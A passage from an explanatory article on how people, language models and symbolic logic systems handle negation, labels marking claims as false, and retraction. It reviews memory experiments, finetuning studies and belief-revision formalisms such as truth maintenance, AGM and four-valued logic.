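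After five minutes of word puzzles, the students took a surprise memory test. They saw each person's name and behaviour again, and wrote down the description. The table shows how often they recalled a negated description without its negation.

| Form of the negation | Trait with a ready opposite | Trait without one |
|---|---|---|
| The word "not" | 9.7% | 45.3% |
| Red background | 19.1% | 30.0% |

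Students who had read that someone was not responsible often remembered that the person was responsible. They remembered the red background better than "not" for traits without an opposite, and worse for traits with one. Mayo and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar signal takes more effort to interpret, which may make people think harder about the description. A familiar signal, such as the face of a known liar, might work differently.

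The students had seen each description three times, and the analysis excluded students who made many errors in the earlier judgments. The figures therefore show how often people forget a negation they have already applied correctly.

Mayo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fiedler and colleagues (1996) in which people watched a video of an apartment and answered questions about objects that weren't in it, such as a hat rack. They correctly denied seeing these objects, but twenty minutes later they mistakenly recognised them more often than absent objects that the questions hadn't mentioned.

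Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) found that negating something can make people more likely to forget it. Giora (2007) argues that negation doesn't always remove the rejected concept from a reader's mind.

### Does understanding a claim mean accepting it?

The American psychologist Daniel Gilbert offered a more general explanation for such errors. Descartes thought that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to believe it, whereas Spinoza thought that understanding an idea includes accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) pointed out that both accounts predict the same answer from someone who has time to finish thinking, but different answers from someone who is interrupted. If Spinoza was right, an interruption should leave people believing false claims without affecting their memory of true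 ones.

To test this, they had 35 students learn supposed translations from the Hopi language, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The words were invented, so the students couldn't rely on what they already knew. After most of the sentences, the screen showed "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later and the students had to press a button.

The interruption had almost no effect on true sentences. Students later identified 55% of them correctly without it and 58% with it. The interruption lowered the figure for false sentences from 55% to 35%.

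Support for Spinoza's view is weaker than that fall suggests. Students called 33% of the interrupted false sentences true, up from 21%, and the rise narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The remaining errors were answers such as "no information". Each student also saw only two interrupted false sentences.

Gilbert and colleagues then tested whether a warning in advance would help. Women watched videos of smiling men, and a label before or after each face told them whether the man's happiness was real. Distraction reduced correct answers about false smiles from 65% to 35%, but did not reduce those about real ones. The position of the label made no detectable difference, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect because the analysis included only 18 women, each distracted on one face of each kind.

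In a third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, then read some false statements about it as fast as they could. Seconds later, they judged whether the same statements were true. Reading a false statement first made them more likely to accept it.

Information marked as false can affect decisions too. In a 1993 experiment by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, people read crime reports that contained statements marked as false, then recommended prison terms. According to an essay on the website Read the Sequences, undistracted readers recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they made it look less serious. Distracted readers recommended nearly twice as long a term in the first case as in the second.

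### What Gilbert's critics found

Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells you almost nothing, since a twyrin could still be anything else. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in a paper also called *Believe It or Not*, suspected that this explained Gilbert's results. They repeated the interruption experiment with statements about people. Some statements were uninformative when false, such as "This person drinks tea for breakfast". Others were informative when false, such as "This person owns a television", since most people own one.

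Interrupting the 20 participants made them more likely to remember a false statement as true, but only when the statement's falsity was uninformative. When its falsity was informative, interruption harmed their memory of false statements no more than their memory of true ones. This fits Mayo and colleagues' finding that people remember a negation better when they can store what it implies.

Hasson and colleagues also tested what people do with a claim before they learn whether it is true. Sixteen students read statements such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best", then quickly decided whether a string of letters was a word. They recognised related words, such as "optimist", in 626 milliseconds when the statement was true, 721 when it was false and 698 when they didn't yet know. If they had accepted the statement by default, their time when they didn't yet know should have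 been close to their time for true statements. False statements did not speed up recognition of words such as "pessimist", so they had not immediately brought the opposite to mind.

Prior knowledge also matters. Richter and colleagues (2009) found Gilbert's pattern for statements people knew little about, such as "Toothpaste contains sulfur", but not for those they could easily check against what they knew, such as "Soft soap is edible". In *Plausibility matters*, a preregistered study, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible claims. The bias towards "true" did not hold for implausible claims, which people seemed to encode as false from the start.

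Guessing could also produce Gilbert's pattern. Suppose that a person recognises a claim and remembers its label with probability d. Otherwise, the person guesses "true" with probability g and "false" with probability 1 − g. The chances of a correct answer are then

true claim: d + (1 − d)g

false claim: d + (1 − d)(1 − g)

If d is 0.5 and g is 0.7, the person is right about 85% of true claims and 65% of false ones, although they remember both labels equally well. If an interruption lowers d to 0.2, the figures become 76% and 44%. Accuracy falls by 21 points for false claims and only 9 points for true ones, even though the interruption affects memory for both labels equally.

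Gilbert and colleagues had considered whether students were guessing. When students mistook new sentences for ones they had studied, they called those sentences false more often than true. But people may guess differently about a sentence they remember seeing.

Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a fuller version of this model to separate memory from guessing. They showed 60 claims about invented brands to 208 people. Each claim had a green badge for "true", a red badge for "false" or no badge. One group saw mostly true claims and the other mostly false ones. If people tag only false claims, as Gilbert's account implies, they should remember red badges better than green ones. Memory for the two badges did not differ significantly in either group.

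This experiment did not interrupt participants, so it tested what they store rather than the effect of distraction. Nadarevic and Bell add that most earlier experiments that controlled for guessing also found equally good memory for truth and falsity.

Gilbert's view still has defenders. *Belief* argues that people who take in a claim while distracted later use it as a premise in reasoning, which guessing on a memory test wouldn't explain. But the evidence makes it unlikely that people accept everything they understand. They seem most likely to accept a false claim when they have no reason to doubt it and knowing it is false would tell them nothing else.

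### Familiar claims and fictional facts

A warning usually has to repeat the claim, and people tend to judge statements they have seen or heard before as more likely to be true than new ones. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2025), in *On the relationship between recognition judgments and truth judgments*, call this the truth effect. A person who remembers a claim but not where it came from (a failure of what psychologists call source memory) may take its familiarity as a sign that it is true.

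Skurnik and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, told younger and older adults that certain consumer claims were false, some of them several times. Repeating the warning helped older adults remember soon afterwards that a claim was false, but three days later it made them more likely to remember the claim as true. Skurnik and colleagues argue that the claim had become familiar while memory of the warning had faded.

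People also pick up false facts from stories they know to be fiction. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, had students read short stories that contained errors about the real world, then take a general knowledge test. The students repeated some of the errors. Warning them that the stories might contain mistakes didn't reduce this, and neither did giving them easier stories, which left them more attention to spare. Having them press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

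Learning from fiction is often reasonable, since a novel set in Paris may describe the streets accurately, and the label "fiction" doesn't mark which details the writer made up.

### After a correction

People sometimes still rely on a claim after hearing and remembering its correction, which is called the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet held cans of paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. When asked afterwards about matters such as the cause of the explosions, many readers still referred to the paint and gas, including readers who could recall the correction.

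A correction that only retracts the claim about the paint and gas leaves the fire without a cause. When Johnson and Seifert gave readers another cause by mentioning evidence of arson, the readers relied much less on the paint and gas.

Pantazi and colleagues cite several other studies in which people based judgments about themselves or others on information they knew to be false. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) found that explicit warnings about this effect reduce it but don't eliminate it. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined the results of 32 studies and found that, on average, misinformation still had a small effect after it was corrected.

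A correction still helps if it reduces a false claim's influence without eliminating it. In a backfire effect, the correction leaves people believing the claim more strongly than if nobody had corrected it. In the best-known example, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) reported that some American conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading that inspectors had found none.

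Later studies have mostly failed to find this. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that reliably backfired. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) corrected claims that people had not met before, to test whether the corrections would spread the claims by making them familiar, and found no consistent evidence that they did. Skurnik and colleagues' result is therefore a poor basis for advising people never to repeat a falsehood when correcting it.

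### How far the comparison with models goes

People and language models are most alike in how they first process "not". The brain signal that Fischler and colleagues measured depended on whether two nouns belonged together. Probes in the early layers of Llama depend on the same thing, while probes in later layers detect truth. However, a model's layers are not a measure of time, and Nieuwland and Kuperberg's results suggest that the order in which people process association and truth depends on the context.

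The resemblance is weaker for labels that call a claim false, because the failure happens at a different point. The students in Mayo and colleagues' study applied the negations correctly, then forgot some of them within minutes. A finetuned model's weights don't change between the end of training and the test, so it forgets nothing in that time. It may never have learned to connect the label with the claim.

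Days after reading a warning, a person has forgotten something that reading it left in memory. A prompt containing the labelled document leaves nothing in a model's weights that could later be lost, so the difference between a prompted model and a finetuned one is not analogous to a person's forgetting.

The effects in people and models also look very different in size, but the tests had too little in common to show whether people are better at using labels. When students in Mayo and colleagues' study recalled what they had read, they lost the negation in 14% of descriptions of traits with an opposite and 38% of those without one. Penman's models resisted the labelled claims in only about 9% of their answers to questions that didn't mention the training documents. A fair comparison would give people and models the same few labelled articles and the same questions, with people answering some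 of them days later.

People and models differ most in why labeling a claim false can fail. In people, the label can fail because something distracts them while they read it, or because the claim stays familiar after they have forgotten the warning. Neither explanation applies to finetuning, where the loss rewards predicting the claim regardless of the label. Repetition reinforces a claim in both people and models, but in people it seems to work through a feeling of familiarity, whereas in a model each repetition adjusts the weights to make the words more probable.

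The same condition may matter to people and models for different reasons. People tend to reject implausible claims when they first read them, and Slocum and colleagues' labels worked best on the claims that were least plausible to their models. People can compare a new claim with what they know before accepting it, whereas in a model the label may absorb more of the learning, as in the toy calculation. No experiment has tested whether models also do something like the human comparison.

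Supplying an alternative also helps both people and models. For Johnson and Seifert's readers, the arson filled a gap in their account of an event. Tian and Rizoiu's models, which had no such account to repair, learned to give a different answer but in some cases could not use it.

People and language models made different errors with fiction. Marsh and Fazio's students accepted what stories said about the real world, where a reader has reason to expect some truth. Penman's models went further and treated the invented dentist himself as real, although everything about him had been labeled imaginary.

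## How logic and knowledge bases handle negation and retraction

People and language models can retain a claim but lose its negation. Symbolic systems avoid this because they store claims as formulas and apply fixed rules to them. If a program stores the formula for "The Varn bridge did not open in 1931", the "not" is part of the formula, and every rule that uses the formula takes it into account. The difficult part for the designer is deciding what a missing entry means and what else to remove when someone withdraws a claim.

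### Negation as an operator

In classical logic, "not" is an operator that turns a claim into one with the opposite truth value. Here, p stands for "The Varn bridge opened in 1931", ¬p for its negation, and ∧ for "and".

| p | ¬p | p ∧ ¬p |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | false |
| false | true | false |

Nothing in the table depends on how familiar or well established p is. But the models that Yoon and colleagues tested were more likely to ignore "not" when they were confident of the original answer.

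The last column is false in both rows, so p and ¬p can't both be true. If a system accepts both, classical logic lets it prove any claim. Let r be "Varn is on the moon".

1. The system accepts p.
2. It also accepts ¬p.
3. From p it can infer "p or r", because an "or" sentence is true whenever one of its parts is.
4. From "p or r" and ¬p it can infer r, because ¬p rules out the other part.

The same steps would prove that Varn is not on the moon. Logicians call this explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* points out that among sets of beliefs that include everything they imply, only one is inconsistent, and it contains every sentence in the language. Two such systems with contradictions about different bridges would therefore have the same beliefs. Some logics, including four-valued ones, avoid explosion by rejecting step 4.

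A contradiction does less damage in a language model than in classical logic, because the model has no rule for deriving every other claim from it. For example, Slocum and colleagues' model could use a false law of gravity and also call that law an error.

### When an entry is missing

A truth table marks every claim as true or false, but a database usually leaves out most claims and their negations. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished two ways of treating these missing claims. Under the open-world assumption, a system answers only what it can prove from its entries. Under the closed-world assumption, it also treats a basic claim as false if it can't prove that claim.

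Reiter's example is a database with four teachers and three students. It lists four teacher-student pairs, two of which include student B. Under the open-world assumption, a query for the teachers who do not teach B returns no one, because no entry rules anyone out. Under the closed-world assumption, it returns the other two teachers. To answer such queries for every student in an open world, someone would have to enter the eight remaining pairs as negative facts.

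Negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. A register of 1,000 bridges, each opened in one of 200 possible years, would need 199,000 negative facts to rule out every wrong year. Reiter showed how a system can work out closed-world answers without listing the negative facts.

The assumption suits a list that is meant to be complete, such as an airline timetable. If no entry in Reiter's airline database connects Vancouver with Toulouse on Air Canada flight 103, that flight doesn't connect the two cities. The assumption doesn't suit a source with gaps. Some of the models in Thelwall's study applied it when they treated a paper as not retracted because its abstract didn't mention a retraction, which an abstract may well omit.

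The closed-world assumption can also create contradictions. Suppose a database contains only the statement that the Varn bridge opened in 1931 or 1934. The system can't prove either year, so it concludes that both are false, which contradicts the entry. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database if each entry has at most one positive fact as its conclusion, which excludes "either/or" statements like this one.

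In *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978), a program decides whether ¬p holds by trying to prove p, and infers ¬p if every possible proof fails. Clark showed that every negation inferred this way follows from a "completed" version of the database, which assumes that the rules for a claim cover all the cases in which it is true (*Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of an AI textbook). If the only rule about tolls is that a bridge charges one when the county owns it, the completed version states that a bridge charges a toll exactly when the county owns it.

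Neither method lets a designer distinguish a false claim from one that is merely missing. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, therefore added another kind of negation, now often called strong negation, so that logic programs could represent incomplete information. According to lecture slides from TU Dresden, if X is the set of claims that a program accepts, "¬a" means that ¬a is in X, while "not a" means only that a is not in X.

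A small database about the Varn bridge shows how the answers can differ. It contains two facts and two rules:

- The bridge opened in 1931.
- The bridge did not charge a toll.
- If the bridge had a tram stop, it carried trams.
- If the bridge carried trams, it had a tram stop.

| Question | Open world | Closed world | Negation as failure | Strong negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it open in 1931? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
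| Did it charge a toll? | no | no | no | no |
| Did it carry a railway? | unknown | no | no | unknown |
| Did it carry trams? | unknown | no | no answer | unknown |

The answers about the toll agree for different reasons. In the open world and with strong negation, "no" comes from the entry denying the toll. In the closed world, that entry makes no difference, because the system would answer "no" without it. Reiter proved that if a database is consistent and each entry has at most one positive conclusion, removing its purely negative entries never changes a closed-world answer. An ordinary logic program can't store the denial, so its "no" comes from failing to prove that there was a toll.

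The two rules about trams depend on each other. They don't prove that the bridge carried trams, so the closed-world answer is "no". A simple version of Clark's procedure would look for a tram stop to prove that there were trams, then look for trams to prove that there was a tram stop, and so on. The search never ends, so it never counts as having failed.

Strong negation gives the same answers here as the open world, but it can do more when a program also has negation as failure. One rule might let a lorry cross if the program can't prove that the bridge is closed, while another might require proof that the bridge is not closed. If there is no entry about closures, only the first rule lets the lorry cross. A designer can also add a rule that infers "¬railway" from "not railway". This closes the world for railways, which makes sense if the register lists every railway bridge, and leaves it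 open for trams.

These assumptions also determine whether a database can represent a retraction. Suppose the *Varn Courier* withdraws its report and a clerk deletes the 1931 entry. An open-world system will then answer "unknown", which is right if nobody knows the date, while a closed-world system will answer "no", as if someone had denied the claim.

### Retraction in a truth maintenance system

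Deleting an entry doesn't remove conclusions that a program has already drawn from it and stored. In the 1970s Jon Doyle, a computer scientist at MIT, designed a system that records where each conclusion came from so that it can find and withdraw those that have lost their support. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) describes the system briefly, and *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes it more fully.

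The system stores claims as nodes and records one or more justifications for each. A justification can require some nodes to be "in", meaning the system currently believes them, and others to be "out", meaning it doesn't. A node is in if at least one of its justifications holds. Doyle stressed that in and out are not the same as true and false. A claim and its negation have separate nodes, and both can be out.

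For the Varn bridge, the nodes might be as follows.

| Node | Claim | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The *Courier* reported that the bridge opened in 1931 | none needed |
| Forgery | The plaque behind the report was a forgery | none yet |
| Opening | The bridge opened in 1931 | Report is in and Forgery is out |
| Lorries | Lorries could cross the river at Varn in 1932 | Opening is in |
| Accounts | The ferry company's accounts end in 1931 | none needed |
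| Ferry | The ferry had closed by 1932 | Opening is in, or Accounts is in |
| Denial | The bridge did not open in 1931 | none yet |

At the start, Forgery and Denial are out and the other nodes are in. Then an expert shows that the plaque was a forgery.

1. The system records a justification for Forgery, which becomes in.
2. Opening required Forgery to be out and has no other justification, so it becomes out.
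3. Lorries depended only on Opening, so it becomes out as well.
4. Ferry loses one of its justifications but stays in because of the accounts.
5. Denial still has no justification and stays out.

The system now treats the claim that the bridge opened in 1931 as neither true nor false, as it should after a retraction. It still treats the claim that the newspaper published the report as true, because that claim has its own node.

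Forgery is separate from the claim and doesn't change the claim's wording, but it determines whether the system believes the claim, because the justification for Opening refers to Forgery. Researchers hoped that labeling a claim as false in training text would work the same way.

Withdrawn conclusions can also come back. Suppose the system had accepted the forgery only as long as it had no evidence that the plaque was genuine. If that evidence appeared, Forgery would become out, and Opening and Lorries would become in again, because the system still has their justifications. Removing a justification is harder. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, notes that Doyle provided no explicit way to do it, and adds a procedure for doing so.

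The system also has to prevent conclusions from supporting each other in a circle. In Doyle's example, x + y = 4, so the system can infer y = 3 from x = 1, and x = 1 from y = 3. Suppose it has recorded both inferences and then loses its outside evidence for both values. If it checked each justification separately, it would keep both values, since each still supports the other. Doyle's system therefore requires a chain of justifications that leads back to a starting point without going in a circle. The same requirement would rule out a date supported only by two newspapers that cite only each other.

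Sometimes the evidence conflicts. Suppose a letter dated 1933 describes the Varn bridge as half built, and the system accepts the letter's date as long as it has no evidence of an error. Opening and the letter now lead to a contradiction. The system traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it, records that they can't all hold, and retracts one of them by justifying a node that had to be out for that assumption to hold. It could therefore conclude that the plaque was a forgery merely because the letter's date and the report are incompatible.

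This procedure depends on a person or another program to identify contradictions, because the system has no access to the meanings of its nodes (Doyle, 1992, *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*). If a contradiction doesn't depend on any assumption, the system leaves it in place.

### Three ways to change a set of beliefs

A different line of research asks how beliefs should change when nobody has recorded the reasons for them. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, set out what became the standard theory, known as AGM after their initials. It represents a person's or system's beliefs as a set K that includes everything the beliefs imply. Write Cn(A) for the set of all consequences of A. There are three operations:

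- Expansion, K + p, adds p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

Retraction corresponds to contraction. Suppose that a consistent belief set K contains p, the claim that the bridge opened in 1931. Contraction must remove p, which is possible because p is not a truth of logic. K did not contain ¬p, because it was consistent, and contraction cannot add beliefs. Contracting by p therefore leaves neither p nor ¬p.

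Denial corresponds to revision, which the Levi identity (after the philosopher Isaac Levi) breaks into two steps:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept a new claim, first withdraw its negation, then add the claim. If the new claim is the denial ¬p, the identity becomes

K * ¬p = (K ÷ p) + ¬p

because ¬¬p is equivalent to p. Accepting a denial therefore means retracting the claim and then making a further commitment. If a system skipped the retraction and only added ¬p, it would have both p and ¬p, and explosion would follow.

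### What happens to the conclusions

Let q be "Lorries could cross the river at Varn in 1932", and let p → q mean that if the bridge opened in 1931, lorries could cross in 1932. Someone who believes p and p → q is committed to q. After the newspaper withdraws its report, should that person still believe q?

AGM allows either answer. Suppose that K contains only p, p → q and their consequences. Contracting by p can then have three results.

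| What remains | Does q remain? |
|---|---|
| q and its consequences | yes |
| "p if and only if q" and its consequences | no |
| p → q and its consequences | no |

None of these sets implies p. The upper two are as large as possible, since restoring any lost belief to either would make it imply p again. The bottom one contains only the beliefs the other two share, and suits someone with no reason to prefer either. The conditional p → q remains in all three sets because it follows from q and also from "p if and only if q".

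Gärdenfors proposed choosing with a ranking of beliefs that he called epistemic entrenchment. More entrenched beliefs are more useful or valuable, and a person should give them up less readily. In this example, q remains exactly when "p or q" is more entrenched than p. The statement "p or q" is equivalent to "if the bridge did not open in 1931, lorries could still cross in 1932". Someone who knows of an older bridge nearby may be surer of this conditional than of the opening date, and if so should keep q.

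A truth maintenance system records the reasons for each belief, so retracting p also removes q unless q has a justification that doesn't require p. Doyle (1992) calls this the foundations approach. The AGM approach is meant to keep as many beliefs as possible as long as they fit together, which philosophers call a coherence approach.

A system that keeps q may go on asserting that lorries crossed the river after losing its only reason to think so. If it drops q because no other justification is on record, it may lose a true belief that had other support nobody recorded. Gärdenfors and the philosopher Gilbert Harman also objected that the foundations approach is psychologically unrealistic, since experiments show that people seldom remember the reasons for their beliefs.

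Another version of belief revision separates basic beliefs from those that merely follow from them. It stores the basic beliefs in a belief base, which need not include its own consequences. The bases {p, q} and {p, p → q} imply the same things, but removing p leaves q in the first and only p → q in the second.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people, Abe and Bob. Both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob believes that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Before the news, they would have given the same answers to questions about the vote.

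The foundations and coherence approaches may differ less than they seem to. Doyle argued in 1992 that both aim to change as little as possible, and *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* reports a proof that the two are mathematically equivalent. The designer's choice is therefore whether to store a set of reasons or a ranking. Doyle argued that a ranking detailed enough to recover the reasons would take at least as much work to update as the reasons would.

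### When a source turns out to be fiction

Minimal change can be the wrong aim when a reader learns that a whole text is unreliable. AGM contraction satisfies a condition called Recovery:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

If someone withdraws a belief and later accepts it again, all the beliefs they gave up with it must return. This seems right for a person who briefly thinks a coin has fallen out of her pocket, then finds it.

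The encyclopedia gives an example in which Recovery seems wrong. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a historical novel, and the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child at all. Later, a reliable source states that she did have a child. The reader should now believe only that she had a child, but Recovery also restores the belief that she had a son and a daughter.

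They return because the contraction removed too little. While the reader believed that Cleopatra had a son, the belief set also contained the consequence "If Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". That conditional doesn't imply that she had a child, so minimal change keeps it. But it came entirely from the novel, and once the reader accepts that she had a child, it again implies that she had a son.

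A belief base can avoid this. If its only basic beliefs are that Cleopatra had a son and that she had a daughter, withdrawing "she had a child" removes both, and nothing left in the base can restore them. A truth maintenance system can do the same if every claim from the novel depends on a node for the novel's reliability. In both cases, the system must hold conditionals like the one about the son only as long as it holds the beliefs they were derived from.

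### How a trained network differs

A language model has no separate component that reverses the truth value of any claim it receives. The closest thing researchers have found is the negation signal in Gemma, which is general enough to resemble an operator but doesn't always change the answer.

A network also has no separate entry for each claim. A clerk can delete the year from the row for the Varn bridge and leave every other row unchanged. Finetuning adjusts many weights at once, and those weights also affect answers about other subjects. Knowledge editing can target one fact, but the developer still has no row to inspect afterwards. Just withdrawing the text doesn't help, as Tian and Rizoiu found with the false capitals.

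The lack of any record of support matters most after a correction. In Tian and Rizoiu's guessing game, some corrected models could give a country's new capital but not use it. A program that looked up the capital each time it played would have used the new one as soon as someone corrected the entry.

Repetition also affects truth maintenance systems and neural networks differently. Slocum and colleagues' documents about each claim all came from one description. A truth maintenance system could trace every claim in those documents back to that description, and withdrawing the description would remove all the claims, however many documents repeated them. Training a network on each document adjusts the weights again, and nothing in the weights marks the adjustments as coming from one source.

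Despite these differences, symbolic systems can also return false claims. Forgery governs Opening only because somebody linked them. If a clerk copied the date from a labelled document into a database but left out the label, the database would return "1931" as readily as the finetuned models return their false claims. A developer could keep the claim's status in a database and add it to the prompt when a user asks about the bridge. The model would then have the label in context, where models handle such information better, though not perfectly.

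### What the symbolic approach costs

Someone has to translate the text into formulas and decide what every "not" and every label applies to. The translator also has to supply background knowledge that a human reader would take for granted. Without a rule that a bridge opens only once, a system can accept both 1931 and 1934 as a bridge's opening year and find no contradiction. A language model could do much of this work, but its mistakes with "not" and with labels would then enter the database as facts.

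Logical methods can also require a lot of computation. A truth table doubles in length with each additional claim, so 30 claims need more than a billion rows. Programs use faster methods, but some problems remain hard in the worst case. Beck cites a proof by Charles Elkan that deciding whether a set of justifications has any acceptable assignment of in and out is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Doyle wanted his system to make the smallest possible change after each update, but this took too long to compute, so the system only approximates it.

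Some sets of justifications have more than one acceptable assignment. If each of two nodes is in whenever the other is out, either could be in, with the other out. *Answer Set Programming A Primer* (2009) describes a related method in which a programmer writes rules that specify a problem, and each acceptable set of conclusions, called an answer set, represents a solution. Having several answer sets is useful for finding all the possible timetables for a school, but less useful for deciding what to believe about a bridge.

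Other sets of justifications have no acceptable assignment, for example when a node must be in if it is out. Doyle reported that such errors usually came from confusing "out" with "false". To make the system believe a claim unless it is false, a programmer should write a justification that requires the claim's negation to be out, but may instead require the claim itself to be out. Beck shows that Doyle's algorithm can return a wrong answer or run forever on circular rules of this kind.

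AGM avoids such loops by describing ideal results without specifying how to compute them. Its belief sets include all the logical consequences of the beliefs in them, which is more than any person or program could work out. According to the encyclopedia, Levi read these sets as the beliefs a person is committed to, not the ones the person actually has.

Logic alone doesn't determine which belief to give up, even with unlimited computing power. If someone believes both the report and the letter and then learns that they can't both be right, removing either one restores consistency. A designer can rank general laws above single facts, but that doesn't help with two documents about one bridge. Somebody has to judge which document is more reliable and enter that judgment as a ranking.

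The designer also has to decide whether the system should accept the new claim. Standard AGM revision accepts every new claim, however absurd. In a variant called credibility-limited revision, the system accepts a claim only if it belongs to a set of credible claims, and otherwise leaves its beliefs unchanged. The theory doesn't specify which claims belong in that set. A language model acquires something like a ranking of claims by credibility from its training, since Slocum and colleagues' models adopted plausible claims more firmly. Developers don't have to write this ranking themselves, but they can't open it and edit a single entry.

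## Whether a claim can be held as asserted and disavowed at once

An ideal reader of a document with a false label would come away knowing what the document says about the Varn bridge and also that it is false. That can sound like believing a contradiction. Whether it is one depends on who asserts the claim, who disavows it, and when. Three situations fit the description:

- A source asserts the claim and the reader rejects it. The *Varn Courier* gives 1931, but the reader knows that the bridge opened in 1934.
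- The evidence both supports and opposes the claim. The *Courier* gives 1931, a letter dated 1933 describes the bridge as half built, and the reader can't tell which is wrong.
- The reader once accepted the claim and has since withdrawn it.

As before, let p be the claim that the bridge opened in 1931. When a reader rejects what a source says, the source asserts p and the reader disavows it, so "the *Courier* asserts p" and ¬p can both be true. When a reader withdraws a claim, the reader asserts p at one time and disavows it later. There is a risk of contradiction only when evidence conflicts, because only then can p and ¬p be held at the same time with equal status.

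A document that labels a claim false contains a disagreement between a source and a reader, even if one person wrote both the claim and the label, because that person presents the claim without asserting it. A system that recorded the claim and the label as two conflicting reports would misread the document.

### Quoting a claim without asserting it

The American computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993), wrote ist(c, p) for "p is true in context c". In the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes is a detective. In the context of American legal history, Holmes is a Supreme Court justice. A reader who rejects the *Courier*'s date holds

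ist(Courier, p) ∧ ¬p

which is consistent, because nothing in the notation allows a program to infer p from ist(Courier, p). The program can still work out what else would be true if the newspaper were right. Let q again be the claim that lorries could cross the river at Varn in 1932.

1. The program has ist(Courier, p) and ist(Courier, p → q).
2. It enters the *Courier*'s context, where it can use p and p → q as ordinary claims, and infers q.
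3. It leaves the context and records ist(Courier, q).

The program itself never accepts q. To accept a claim from a source, it needs an extra rule, such as "if the *Courier* gives a date, the date is correct". McCarthy used the term "lifting rules" for rules that carry claims from one context to another. If a source turns out to be unreliable, the program can drop the rule and keep its record of what the source said.

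Dropping the rule leaves p undecided, since an unreliable newspaper can still print a correct date. To represent the date as wrong, the program must also include ¬p.

The Resource Description Framework (RDF), a format for exchanging data on the web, now has a direct way to quote a claim. RDF stores information as triples of a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (Varn bridge, opened, 1931). According to W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), from the body that sets web standards, a triple can also be the object of another triple. It then denotes a proposition without claiming that the proposition is true. A clerk could enter:

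- (report, reifies, (Varn bridge, opened, 1931))
- (report, made by, *Courier*)

"Reifies" links the report to the proposition it concerns. These entries assert that the *Courier* made the report, but they assert the opening date only if the clerk also enters (Varn bridge, opened, 1931) as a separate triple. A 2025 tutorial from W3C's working group illustrates the difference with a triple for the claim that the moon is made of cheese, which denotes a false proposition.

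The names in a quoted triple refer to the same things as they do elsewhere, so a program can compare the *Courier*'s date with one that the database asserts. Several reports can also share one proposition. But "reifies" is deliberately vague. The first item in the link can be a statement, a belief or even an event that made the proposition true, so the clerk has to add that this one is a claim. Quoting a triple also doesn't deny it, and RDF has no "not" of its own. To reject 1931, the clerk needs an extension such as OWL 2, which provides a way to state that a relation doesn't hold.

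In RDF, labeling a statement false cannot undo its assertion. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Semantics* requires extensions to be monotonic, so they can add conclusions but never cancel any that the basic rules allow. If the clerk has entered the date as an ordinary triple, adding another triple that marks it as false leaves the date asserted. To record the date without asserting it, the clerk has to remove the ordinary triple and keep only the quoted one.

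Quoted triples are new in RDF 1.2, which W3C published as a Candidate Recommendation in April 2026. Developers try out a specification at this stage before final approval, and RDF 1.1 was still the latest approved version at the time. Designers who want to keep a whole novel or newspaper apart from their own data can use a feature already in RDF 1.1, the named graph, which is a separate set of triples with its own name.

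### When the evidence conflicts

A system that quotes its sources must still decide what to answer when two sources it trusts disagree. In *A Useful Four-Valued Logic* (1977), the American philosopher Nuel Belnap designed a logic for a computer that receives information from several generally reliable sources, any of which might be mistaken. The values in his logic record what someone has told the computer about a claim, rather than whether the claim is true.

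| Value of p | Told that p is true? | Told that p is false? | Value of ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|
| true only | yes | no | false only |
| false only | no | yes | true only |
| both | yes | yes | both |
| neither | no | no | neither |

Negation swaps told true and told false, so a claim that has been told both true and false, or neither, has the same value as its negation. An "or" sentence counts as told true if at least one part is told true, and as told false if both parts are told false.

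These rules block explosion, the classical proof of any claim from a contradiction. Suppose that p has the value "both" because of the *Courier* and the letter, and that r, "Varn is on the moon", has the value "false only". The computer has been told that p is true, so "p or r" counts as told true. It has also been told that ¬p is true. In classical logic, "p or r" and ¬p together prove r. Here that step is invalid because it leads from claims that count as told true to one that doesn't. A report of ¬p no longer rules out p, so the contradiction about the bridge doesn't prove unrelated claims.

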